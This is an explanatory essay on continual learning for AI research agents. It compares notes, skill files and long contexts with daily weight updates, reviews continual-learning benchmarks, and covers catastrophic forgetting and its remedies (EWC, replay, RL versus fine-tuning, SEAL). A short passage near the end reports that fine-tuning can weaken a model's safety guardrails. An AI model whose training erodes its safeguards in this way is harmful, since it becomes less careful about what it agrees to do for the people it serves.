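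When lessons are scarce, Patel favours on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a long session, the copy of the model that has the whole session in its context becomes the teacher. The developer then trains the model to make the same predictions without that context as it works on real problems. This requires no outside score, and the model gets feedback on every token instead of one grade at the end. More speculatively, the model could build a simulation of its workplace and train there, which Patel calls dreaming. In 2025 he had seen no obvious way to add continual learning. A year later he could list several candidates, and he suspected the main difficulty was choosing what the updates should optimize.

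His sketch of late 2027 reflects this change. In it, an agent works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If it gets a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the agent learned, and models now improve mainly through this kind of experience. In the August essay he imagines a base model that changes every day because of millions of work sessions. Both would be rolling updating, with the weekly version at the slow end. Patel doesn't give a probability for either, and in August he still wrote about continual learning that works as something in the future.

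### Whether a monthly model counts

Patel's weekly cycle resembles the monthly fine-tuning on work sessions that *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* dismisses as "only a bandaid". The essay distinguishes between a model's world model (its general understanding of how things work) and its world state (its knowledge of its current situation). The research agent's world model includes the fact that compact number formats can fail at high learning rates. Its world state includes the facts that Monday's first run collapsed and that the second is half finished.

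Monthly training improves only the world model. The world state exists in the context and disappears with it, whereas people keep both a world model and a world state and turn one into the other throughout their lives. According to the essay, monthly training should therefore produce very powerful coding agents that still can't take over whole jobs.

The objection applies to periodic updating and, to a large extent, to rolling updating. Tuesday's version may handle number formats slightly better, but it still needs notes or a saved context for the status of Monday's experiments. The objection doesn't apply to strict online learning, because the working agent's current experience changes its own weights. Nothing in the essay suggests that periodic or rolling updating is infeasible. A developer could retrain its agents every day, and so fulfil the 2027 forecast, without solving the problem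 the essay describes.

AI safety researchers are also divided about the timing. In a small 2026 survey, five of the seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30%. The highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Seven people are far too few to represent the field, and widespread use is a stricter condition than internal use at one company. One respondent who answered 40% would have given about 65% for working prototypes, even if cost, reliability or security problems kept them from spreading.

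## The view that memory and frequent new models are enough

Several other close observers of the field doubt that developers will soon need to train what agents learn at work into their weights, as Patel wants. They expect weights to stay fixed between versions. Long contexts and written notes would carry what an agent learns from one session to the next, and general improvement would come with each new model. If they are right, research agents could get much better by the end of 2027 without daily weight updates, which would add too little to be worth the trouble.

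*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers today largely frame continual learning as a matter of managing context.

### How a fixed model carries a lesson forward

In the earlier example of Monday's collapsed run, the agent can add a one-line warning before the session ends to a short file that the harness puts into the context of every new session. It can save a full account of both runs in a folder, which later copies open only if they need it. It can also write a skill file for running a ten-minute check of a number format before a long run. A skill file is a document that sets out a procedure and sometimes includes a small program. If the session becomes too long for the context, the harness replaces the older part with a summary.

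Good notes are hard to write because the model has to judge which of its knowledge came from the session rather than its weights, and then guess how a copy without the session will understand the note. Developers can train this skill with ordinary RL before release. The model finishes a task and writes notes, then a fresh copy tries a related task with the notes in its context. The reward depends on how well both tasks went, with a small penalty for longer notes.

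Short notes take a long time to fill a context. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens of notes a day and the harness reserves half of a million-token context for them, the space lasts 250 days. By then the developer will probably have a newer model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

The economist Samuel Hammond argued in February 2026 that text in the context already acts much like a change to the weights. The mathematics of attention, the part of the network that looks back at earlier tokens, shows what he means. Each earlier token i leaves a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ in the key-value cache. For the current token, the network forms a query q, compares it with every key and adds up the values of those that match. In a simplified layer, which leaves out the usual rescaling of the matches and also applies a fixed weight matrix W to q, the output is

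Wq + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (W + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The layer behaves as if its weights were W plus a correction built from the context. One step of ordinary training on examples with inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ changes W by η Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)xᵢᵀ, where η is the learning rate. This change has the same form as the correction, with xᵢ as the key and the scaled error as the value. The match is exact only in simple cases like this one, and the correction is lost when the cache is cleared.

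Hammond expects developers eventually to convert the cache into a small lasting change to the weights and to check the changed model against the old one. But he doesn't think they would gain much from this while they keep releasing smarter base models every few months. Keeping users' data out of the weights also avoids a privacy problem.

### Why some observers think this will do

The argument predates the 2026 models. In August 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert answered Patel's first essay in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He agreed that language models won't learn as humans do, but thought this wouldn't change the path AI was on. He expected that solving continual learning would produce a new type of AI, separate from today's language-model systems, which would meanwhile improve through "more context and more horsepower". Reasoning models had become better at using the information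 they were given, and Lambert thought that with good retrieval they would appear from the outside to be learning continually.

Six months later, the policy analyst Dean Ball changed his mind after using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. When he gave Opus a complex project, it searched his machine for earlier ones. It might find that an unrelated project from two months before had needed a non-obvious step to prepare the same dataset, and include that step in its plan. Ball thought an engineer would learn this kind of thing over weeks on the job, and he struggled to see why Opus's use of past projects shouldn't count as on-the-job learning. His account is one user's impression, and the approach he describes works only if the earlier work is still available in readable form.

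Patel raised that condition when he interviewed Amodei in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He suggested that coding agents do well without learning on the job because a codebase serves as an external memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei took this as support for his own position. He argued that if a model can read the code into its context and then do what takes a new employee six months to learn, the context has replaced learning on the job. He added that unfamiliarity with a company's code was "not high up on the list of complaints" about Claude Code.

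AI research falls between coding and video editing in this respect. The code, logs and results exist as files, but often only the team remembers why it dropped an idea. That gap should shrink as agents do more of the work, because an agent's whole session can be saved, including the ideas it rejected.

Amodei described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought in-context learning, together with the broad skills from pretraining and RL, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. He also saw a good chance that within a year or two developers would solve continual learning, meaning a single model that learns on the job. One of his ideas for solving it was to make the context longer. That forecast could come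 true without more frequent weight updates, so it is weak evidence for daily training.

Mowshowitz sided with Amodei. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), he took up Patel's test case, the video editor, and bet that Opus 4.6 could learn to do most of the job if people gave it as much attention over six months as they give a new employee. It would need extensive notes and continual human supervision. He joked that by the end of the six months the work would be running on Opus 5.1.

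### Lessons that expire with the model

Mowshowitz's *AI #155* (2026) compares agents to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and lives by his notes. He calls notes and weight updates substitutes, though also complements, and concedes that weight updates "done properly" would be a big deal. His main objection to putting lessons in the weights is that a lesson trained into one model doesn't pass to its successor, so every few months the developer would have to start the process again "or stay one model behind". The new model can use an existing notes file on its first day.

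If a new model arrives every 60 days and lessons come in evenly, a lesson trained into the weights is useful for an average of 30 days before its model is replaced. With a new model every 180 days, the average is 90 days.

The objection is strongest for a customer who trains a private copy. A developer that updates its own research agents still has Monday's log when the next model arrives and can include it in that model's training. The developer has to train on the log twice, but it doesn't have to repeat the failed experiment. Some of the second training will be wasted because the old log is off-policy for the new model. Even so, a company whose failed experiments tie up thousands of chips could find thirty days of slightly better choices worth a nightly training run.

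On this view, developers still update the weights periodically, by releasing new models frequently. Mowshowitz doubts that they would gain much by shortening the interval between updates to a day, as in Kokotajlo's forecast. He expected skills and context to be "plenty good enough", and this to be clear before the end of 2026.

### What research agents did in 2026

Amodei said in February 2026 that the agents companies deploy have fixed weights and don't learn continuously. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has since disclosed research agents that learn during use. Their research agents' results this year are therefore the best available evidence of how far a model with fixed weights can get.

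In February, Amodei estimated that coding models sped up overall progress by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That is a multiplier of at most about 1.2, while *AI 2027* has 1.5 for early 2026. Mowshowitz thought the true speedup had to be higher. By June, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged and that its typical engineer shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a summary in *The Continual Learning Opportunity* by the venture-capital firm Flybridge.

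Lines of code are a poor measure of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic instead estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

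Both sets of figures come from companies that profit from looking advanced, and outsiders can't check them. If the figures are roughly right, they are evidence against the strongest version of Patel's bottleneck. Claude's share grew at least 26-fold in six months, while Anthropic moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Periodic model updates, with better tools and memory, seem able to explain that growth.

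The figures are much weaker evidence about what daily updates would add, because neither company has published a comparison with agents that had them. Experience may also matter most in the work that agents don't yet lead. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks of a few days, which can fit into a context window with some summarizing, whereas Patel's editors took months to become good. It would help to know why people had to step in. Better notes could supply a fact about the project that the agents lacked, but if they chose badly with all the facts available, they probably need more training.

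### Benchmarks of learning through notes and skills

A high score on a series of tasks can mean that a model learned along the way or that it was good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running every system twice. In one run it keeps its history from task to task, and in the other it starts each task fresh. Let r₁ be its average reward with the history, r₀ its average reward without it, and r_max the highest possible reward. Its gain is

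(r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with its history has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six domains, from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. In the database domain, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. For example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward the fewer it needs, so remembering how the tables work helps. Halfway through, a migration renames tables, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer correct.

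Models from early 2026 captured at most about a quarter of the available improvement. The best system was also the simplest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context, which gained 25.4%. The same model keeping its own notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each task, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive, at $62.80 for a full run. Snorkel AI, a company whose staff helped build the benchmark, says that one memory system cost eight times as much as plain context for a third of the gain. Agents often kept early wrong beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

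Written skills do no better on average. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has agents write and refine skills from a few sample tasks, then tests the skills on further examples of the same task. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more varied tasks, with 100 in each of five fields, in order of difficulty, so that a skill from one task could help with a different one later. After each task, the agent receives feedback and may add or rewrite skills. Working through the tasks in sequence raised scores by 16.9% compared with starting each one fresh, and it helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field.

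To find out how much of this came from the skill files, Guan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex the same tasks and feedback in three fields but didn't let it write skills.

| Condition (GPT-5.3-Codex; law, finance and healthcare) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starts each task fresh | 0.466 |
| Keeps earlier tasks and feedback in context | 0.605 |
| Also writes and revises skill files | 0.602 |

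Experience helped a lot, but the skill files added nothing on average. They helped where the output had to be exact, and in healthcare they doubled the score on tasks that a program checks, from 0.25 to 0.50. On open-ended tasks they made results slightly worse, perhaps because the agent had written its skills too closely around earlier grading criteria. Research involves both kinds of work. A skill file may preserve the steps for launching a training run but do little to preserve a sense of which runs are worth launching.

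Stronger models write better memory files. The older GPT-4o saved 384 skills and reused them less often than GPT-5.3-Codex, which saved 205. But a stronger model didn't always gain more from experience. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the best scores when starting fresh but improved the least, on average, from working through tasks in sequence.

The newest results come from *Continual Learning Exam*, whose 120 tasks each consist of five work assignments in one job. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments build on its earlier work. All 17 systems tested had fixed weights and kept their notes and skills from task to task. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 28 tasks. When agents that failed received a diagnosis and a second try, the median system's pass rate rose by only 5.3 percentage points. These scores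 reflect general ability as well as learning, because failing one hard assignment blocks the rest of the task. The second try also measures how well an agent repairs one piece of work rather than whether it does the next one better.

Given these results, "plenty good enough" looks premature for October 2026, but the results aren't evidence for weight updates either. All the systems described here had fixed weights, so the scores don't show whether nightly training would have raised the 25% score to 50% or lowered it to 10%. The benchmarks also don't follow an agent through months of work on one research program, where the two approaches should differ most.

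### The price of a very long context

Since plain context beat the more elaborate memory systems, the obvious next step is to keep more context. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that about 40 million tokens could hold several months of work experience, if text and audio are enough to record it. Eight months of computer use would take 10 billion tokens.

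The first obstacle is memory, which was Patel's objection to long contexts. The hosting company Baseten points out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) that the key-value cache can outgrow the weights themselves. At Patel's figure for Llama 3, this happens after about 440,000 tokens. A context of 40 million tokens would need 12.8 terabytes, roughly 90 times as much as the weights, and 10 billion tokens would need 3.2 petabytes. Computation grows faster than memory because standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Reading 40 million tokens takes about 1,600 times as many comparisons as reading one million. Newer designs reduce both memory and computation, and copies that start from the same history can share one cache, which would help a company that runs thousands of agents on the same project.

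The other obstacle is that quality can fall as contexts get longer. Patel told Amodei that context lengths had barely grown for two years and that people noticed models getting worse with very long contexts. Amodei replied that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it serves. He considers longer contexts an engineering problem, not a research one, although he admitted that he no longer follows the details. Patel pointed out that training on longer contexts may also leave a developer with fewer examples for the same compute. On *Continual Learning Bench*, agents relied too heavily on recent tasks and neglected older ones that mattered, even though the full history usually fit into the context, so a larger context alone wouldn't correct this.

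Notes avoid most of these costs only by leaving things out, so a developer that relies on memory has to choose between an expensive full record and a cheaper summary that may lack important details. Nightly training would be a third option, but it has its own costs.

### Where the three views part

Kokotajlo, Patel and Mowshowitz could accept all of these results and still expect different things by the end of 2027, because they would answer five further questions differently.

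One question is whether a model can be trained every day without losing old skills. Notes don't change the model's weights, so the more damage a nightly update does, the stronger Mowshowitz's position looks. A related question is whether better learning methods exist and work in large models. This matters more for what Patel wants than for Kokotajlo's crude version.

Production engineering could make continuous training impractical even if the learning works. A developer would have to train, test and replace a model every day without interrupting the agents that use it, and would have to weigh the cost against that of long contexts. Getting feedback is just as important. An agent can record an uncertain lesson in its notes and say how doubtful it is, but training requires a signal of which actions to reinforce, and in research that signal often comes slowly.

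The last question is what leading developers do internally. They may already update their models daily, or they may have tried it and found that a new model every couple of months, with good notes, gave them most of the benefit.

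## Why new training erases old skills, and how far this can be limited

Many of a model's skills depend on the same weights, so an agent trained on Monday's logs may get better at choosing number formats but worse at writing statistics code, even though the logs contain no statistics code. The case for daily updating depends partly on how much old skill each update destroys and how hard that is to prevent.

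### Two tasks and two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, the correct output for the input (1, 1) is 1. In task B, the correct output for (1, 0) is 0. The model starts with the weights (0.5, 0.5), so it gets A right but outputs 0.5 on B.

Suppose the model now trains on B alone. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the second input in task B is 0, so w₂ doesn't change. w₁ falls to 0, leaving the weights at (0, 0.5). The model now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The error on B falls steadily during this training, so tracking that error alone would not reveal the loss on A.

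The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, so the model had room for both, but training on B did not push w₂ up. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (October 2026), a case study that also reviews the theory, mentions a proof that forgetting can occur even when one solution fits every task.

The damage depends on how much the inputs overlap. If A's input had been (0, 1), the fall in w₁ would not have affected A. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, argues for modelling forgetting directly as interference between tasks. When a network's internal features stay fixed, forgetting exactly equals this interference. In a deep network the features also change, which makes the damage harder to predict.

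Replay prevents new training from erasing old skills by mixing in old examples. In the table, the model trains on A and B together, and each step changes the weights by half the error times the input.

| Step | Weights | Answer to A (correct: 1) | Answer to B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0.625) | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.188, 0.688) | 0.875 | 0.188 |
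| 10 | (0.04, 0.93) | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The first step increases the error on A, as before. But A is still in the training data, so its error now pushes w₂ up, and the weights approach (0, 1).

### Making important weights harder to change

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989 as "catastrophic interference". For a long time, many researchers thought it was unavoidable in neural networks that learn one task after another. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, accepted that mixing the data from all tasks prevents it, but objected that the stored data would grow with the number of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), doesn't need the old data. While the model learns task B, training minimizes

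L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here θ stands for all the weights and θᵢ for one of them. L_B(θ) is the error on task B, and θ*_A,ᵢ is the value that weight i had after training on task A. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information matrix and measures how sensitive the model's outputs on task A are to a small change in weight i. λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The second term pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that mattered more for task A.

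Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sets of ten Atari games. The agent never learned to play more than one game with ordinary training but learned several with EWC, though it scored lower than ten separately trained networks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on small image tasks, in a paper with the same title. They also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

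The two-weight model shows one limit of EWC. Both weights matter equally to task A, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. Nothing pulls w₂ away from its old value, and with λ = 1, training stops at (0.25, 0.5). The model then outputs 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, both wrong. EWC misses (0, 1), which solves both tasks, because it rates the importance of each weight separately, while task A depends only on their sum. The full Fisher matrix would capture this dependence, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 70 billion weights.

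Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found that their method, EWC, overstated the certainty that some weights were unimportant. It also has to recalculate the weights' importance whenever the task changes, and a research agent may switch between debugging, reading and statistics many times an hour. In large models, EWC and related methods need extra computation and records for each weight, which are hard to fit into training spread over thousands of chips.

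### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training data can also limit forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy fixed worked answers. They trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The worked answers for mathematics and chemistry came from the models DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can.

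The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks for Qwen and drawer-opening tasks for the robot. With RL, the old abilities hardly changed as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning consistently damaged the old abilities, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in them.

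Their explanation uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt x, let π₀(y | x) be the original model's probability of giving the answer y, and π(y | x) the trained model's. Then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained model almost never gives answers that the original often gave.

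An agent might have to repair crashed training runs that can be fixed either by lowering the learning rate or by switching to the ordinary number format. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Model | Lowers the learning rate | Switches format | Fails | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| After RL on its own attempts | 62% | 37% | 1% | 0.43 |
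| After copying an engineer who always switches format | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.20 |

Both trained models succeed 99% of the time, but copying the engineer's examples moved the model about five times as far from its original behavior as RL did. RL makes the successful part of the model's existing behavior more likely, so the model keeps using both repairs. Copying replaces one habit with another, even though the first one worked.

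Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a simple right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully successful behaviour closest to the starting model. Real neural networks don't fully meet these conditions, and the proof measures KL in the opposite direction from the formula above, so the experimental evidence is more important. KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight changes explained only 58%, even after weighting each change by its Fisher importance, as EWC does.

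Two further experiments suggest that the data matter more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the small network's existing behaviour, supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. On the chemistry questions, they found that forgetting depended on whether the model had produced the answers itself during training, and that learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference. Training on failures such as Monday's collapsed run may therefore teach an agent something useful, but it probably won't protect its other skills.

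### Fresh logs and slow learning

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When they trained the largest Llama on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38 points. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that grades each attempt against others at the same problem, raised the score by 15 points with no loss on the other tasks.

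They also tested how fresh the data have to be. A model trained repeatedly on correct answers from its original version still forgot a lot. But when it produced new answers before each pass through the data, even supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. Rolling updates could work similarly, with one pass each night over the logs the current version wrote that day. A two-month schedule relies more on old logs. Recordings of human experts are off-policy however recent they are, because the model didn't produce them.

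This protection slows learning. RL gets a sparse and often late signal, and *TSRL* (2026), a paper on continual training of agents, notes that RL usually needs far more interaction data than supervised fine-tuning. It also warns that RL may not fully restore what an earlier supervised stage erased. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examined a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and found that RL preserved more of its internal circuits but adapted more slowly to science questions. Preserving old skills is of little use to a developer if a night of RL teaches the agent almost nothing new.

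The evidence for the KL rule is weaker than the evidence for the advantage of RL. Chen and colleagues found that the rule didn't always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On one dataset, higher KL went with more forgetting, but on another it often went with less. There were only six results for each combination of model and task, so this casts doubt on the rule but doesn't refute it. A developer could use KL as an early warning of forgetting, but would still have to test the old skills.

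### Many updates in a row

*RL's Razor* measured forgetting after one round of training, but a developer that updated its agents daily would train them hundreds of times a year. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in sequence. They chose recent datasets that the model was unlikely to have seen, because an old skill is easier to keep if pretraining already covered it. They argue that forgetting looked milder in earlier studies because pretraining had covered the skills tested.

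The table gives their results for the version with 4 billion weights. GSPO is another RL algorithm. CPO, their own method, finds the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and discourages further changes to them in later training.

| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average after all five tasks | Other benchmarks (59.5% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
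| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

RL still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but it lost 11 to 14 points, which is far from nothing. Luo and colleagues think KL on the new task predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. What matters is how much the model's behaviour changes on the old tasks. They prove an upper limit on the loss:

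loss ≤ B √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards on the old task, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL per token on the old task. The guarantee is weak for long answers. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and the reward runs from 0 to 1, D must stay below two millionths to guarantee that the loss is at most 0.1. The actual loss may be much smaller, but a developer can't establish that from this formula.

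Other experiments with successive tasks had similar results. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost about 20 points to forgetting over ten image-classification tasks, and more if it didn't reason before answering. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) compared training on three families of puzzles one after another with training on all of them together. Training in sequence gave a lower score on the weakest task, and the results depended on the order.

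These experiments change the task abruptly, which probably makes them harsher than nightly updates. An agent's research changes little from one day to the next, and most of the skills it needs will appear in the logs again within days, so the skills at risk are those it uses rarely. But ten updates are far fewer than a year's worth, and small losses can build up. If each update erased 0.1% of what remained of a rarely used skill, 31% of the skill would be gone after 365 updates.

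There is also no good public evidence that making models larger solves the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found the same trade-off each time. They say nobody knows how KL relates to forgetting in frontier models. Leading developers may have tested this privately, since they already train their models in several stages.

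### When a network stops learning well

A network can keep its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that this tends to happen when a network trains for a long time on changing data, and that it starts earlier in smaller networks. Their experiments used image tasks and networks quite unlike today's language models.

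*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for plasticity loss in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents individual tokens. The researchers trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

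All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens. The largest at first improved slightly, probably because knowing other languages helped. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Researchers have therefore observed this loss of learning ability in language models trained on real text, though only in models that are tiny by current standards.

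The decline also occurred when the models trained on a steady mixture of languages, so replay may prevent forgetting without preserving plasticity. Still, loss of plasticity is unlikely to prevent daily updating by the end of 2027. Developers already fine-tune models successfully after pretraining them on many trillions of tokens, and a company that starts from a newly pretrained model every few months never has to keep one network learning for years. The problem is more serious for a single agent meant to keep learning for many years.

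### What a developer can pay for

A leading developer is in a much better position than EWC's inventors assumed, because it has its old training data, its practice tasks and thousands of tests. It can mix old material into every update, a method called replay. Transformer lists this among the workarounds that AI companies already use. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its version of replay consistently reduced forgetting in language models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights.

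If a share ρ of the training material is old, training on the same amount of new material takes 1 / (1 − ρ) times as much compute as training on the new material alone, assuming every example takes the same compute. The compute doubles when half the material is old and is five times as high when 80% is old. In RL, old answers gradually become off-policy, so it is better to keep the old tasks and have the current model attempt them again, which takes additional compute.

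The developer also has to choose the right material. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal text with training on a broad, general-purpose dataset. The general data didn't reliably cause less forgetting, and it caused slightly more in mathematics and reasoning. This suggests that a generic mixture won't protect every skill, though the comparison didn't directly test replaying a model's own old tasks.

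Safety behaviour needs the same protection. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning on school mathematics weakened a model's safety guardrails. If a developer replayed only research tasks, the model could become better at research but less careful about what it agreed to do.

Tests can catch some of the forgetting that replay doesn't prevent, if the developer compares each version with old checkpoints as well as with the previous day's. Suppose a skill starts at 80% accuracy and loses 0.1% of its current accuracy each night. The first night's drop is 0.08 points, which is too small to detect even with a test of 10,000 questions, where chance alone typically shifts the score by about 0.4 points. After 90 nights the drop is almost 7 points, which the same test can easily detect. By then the developer has to repair the skill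 or discard weeks of updates.

A lab could prevent skill losses from building up by restarting from the same original checkpoint each night and training on all the logs since that checkpoint's release. Over 60 days, this would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 days' worth of logs instead of 60. Restarting once a week would take much less compute.

Some forgetting is harmless or even useful. An agent doesn't need to remember the commands for a cluster that the company has shut down. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that a continual learner should retain everything. The developer of a research agent can decide which losses to accept.

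Forgetting adds work to periodic updating but doesn't prevent it, because developers have time to mix old and new data, run long tests and start again if necessary. The same is probably true of rolling updating inside a company, though it would take more compute and risk slow losses in skills that nobody tests. No public experiment has confirmed this with a frontier model over hundreds of updates. But developers can discard bad updates, so they wouldn't need to solve forgetting completely before starting.

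The reply is much weaker for strict online learning. An agent could mix a few stored examples into each update, but it would choose its next experiment using the changed weights before anyone had run a full set of tests. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed that a model which recognizes its current task from the context could change its weights in a more targeted way. Newer methods such as sparse memory fine-tuning and sleep-like consolidation are also meant to make each update less destructive. Without such a method, an agent that learned from every experiment would have no reliable protection for the skills it wasn't using.

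## New methods for lasting learning and the scale at which they were tested

Ordinary fine-tuning with replay might be enough for a crude daily update, but several research groups want a model that retains a lesson from a single document or session. Their methods aim to turn raw experience into something a network can learn from and to change the weights without damaging older skills. Most of the experiments taught models with 1 to 8 billion weights facts, puzzles or languages rather than research work.

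### Models that write their own training material

A raw log can be hard to learn from. An agent that trains on the sentence "the compact format collapsed at a high learning rate" may learn to repeat it but still choose the same settings next week. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that trains a model to rewrite new information before learning it, much as a student turns a lecture into notes before an exam.

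The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit" (SE), such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the self-edit changes the weights from θ to θ′:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers repeat this with several self-edits and train the original model to write self-edits like the ones that helped. They first tried GRPO and another standard RL algorithm, but training was unstable, so they used ordinary fine-tuning on the successful self-edits instead.

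These trial updates would take a lot of compute if each one changed the whole network, so SEAL uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, LoRA trains about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Fine-tuning on the passages themselves gave 33.5% correct answers. Fine-tuning on self-edits from the trained model gave 47.0%, which was higher than the result with training material written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

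Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles with colored grids, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Each self-edit specifies how to rotate, flip or resize the worked examples to make more training data, and sets the learning rate. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that the model could solve with the right training settings. The model solved none of them from its context alone. With five self-edits per puzzle, 8 of the 40 self-edits succeeded (20%) before RL and 29 (72.5%) afterward.

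To use SEAL for research, a developer would need a test for each lesson in the outer loop. Answering a question about a passage takes a second, but testing whether an agent has learned to choose better training settings may require additional training runs, repeated for every candidate self-edit.

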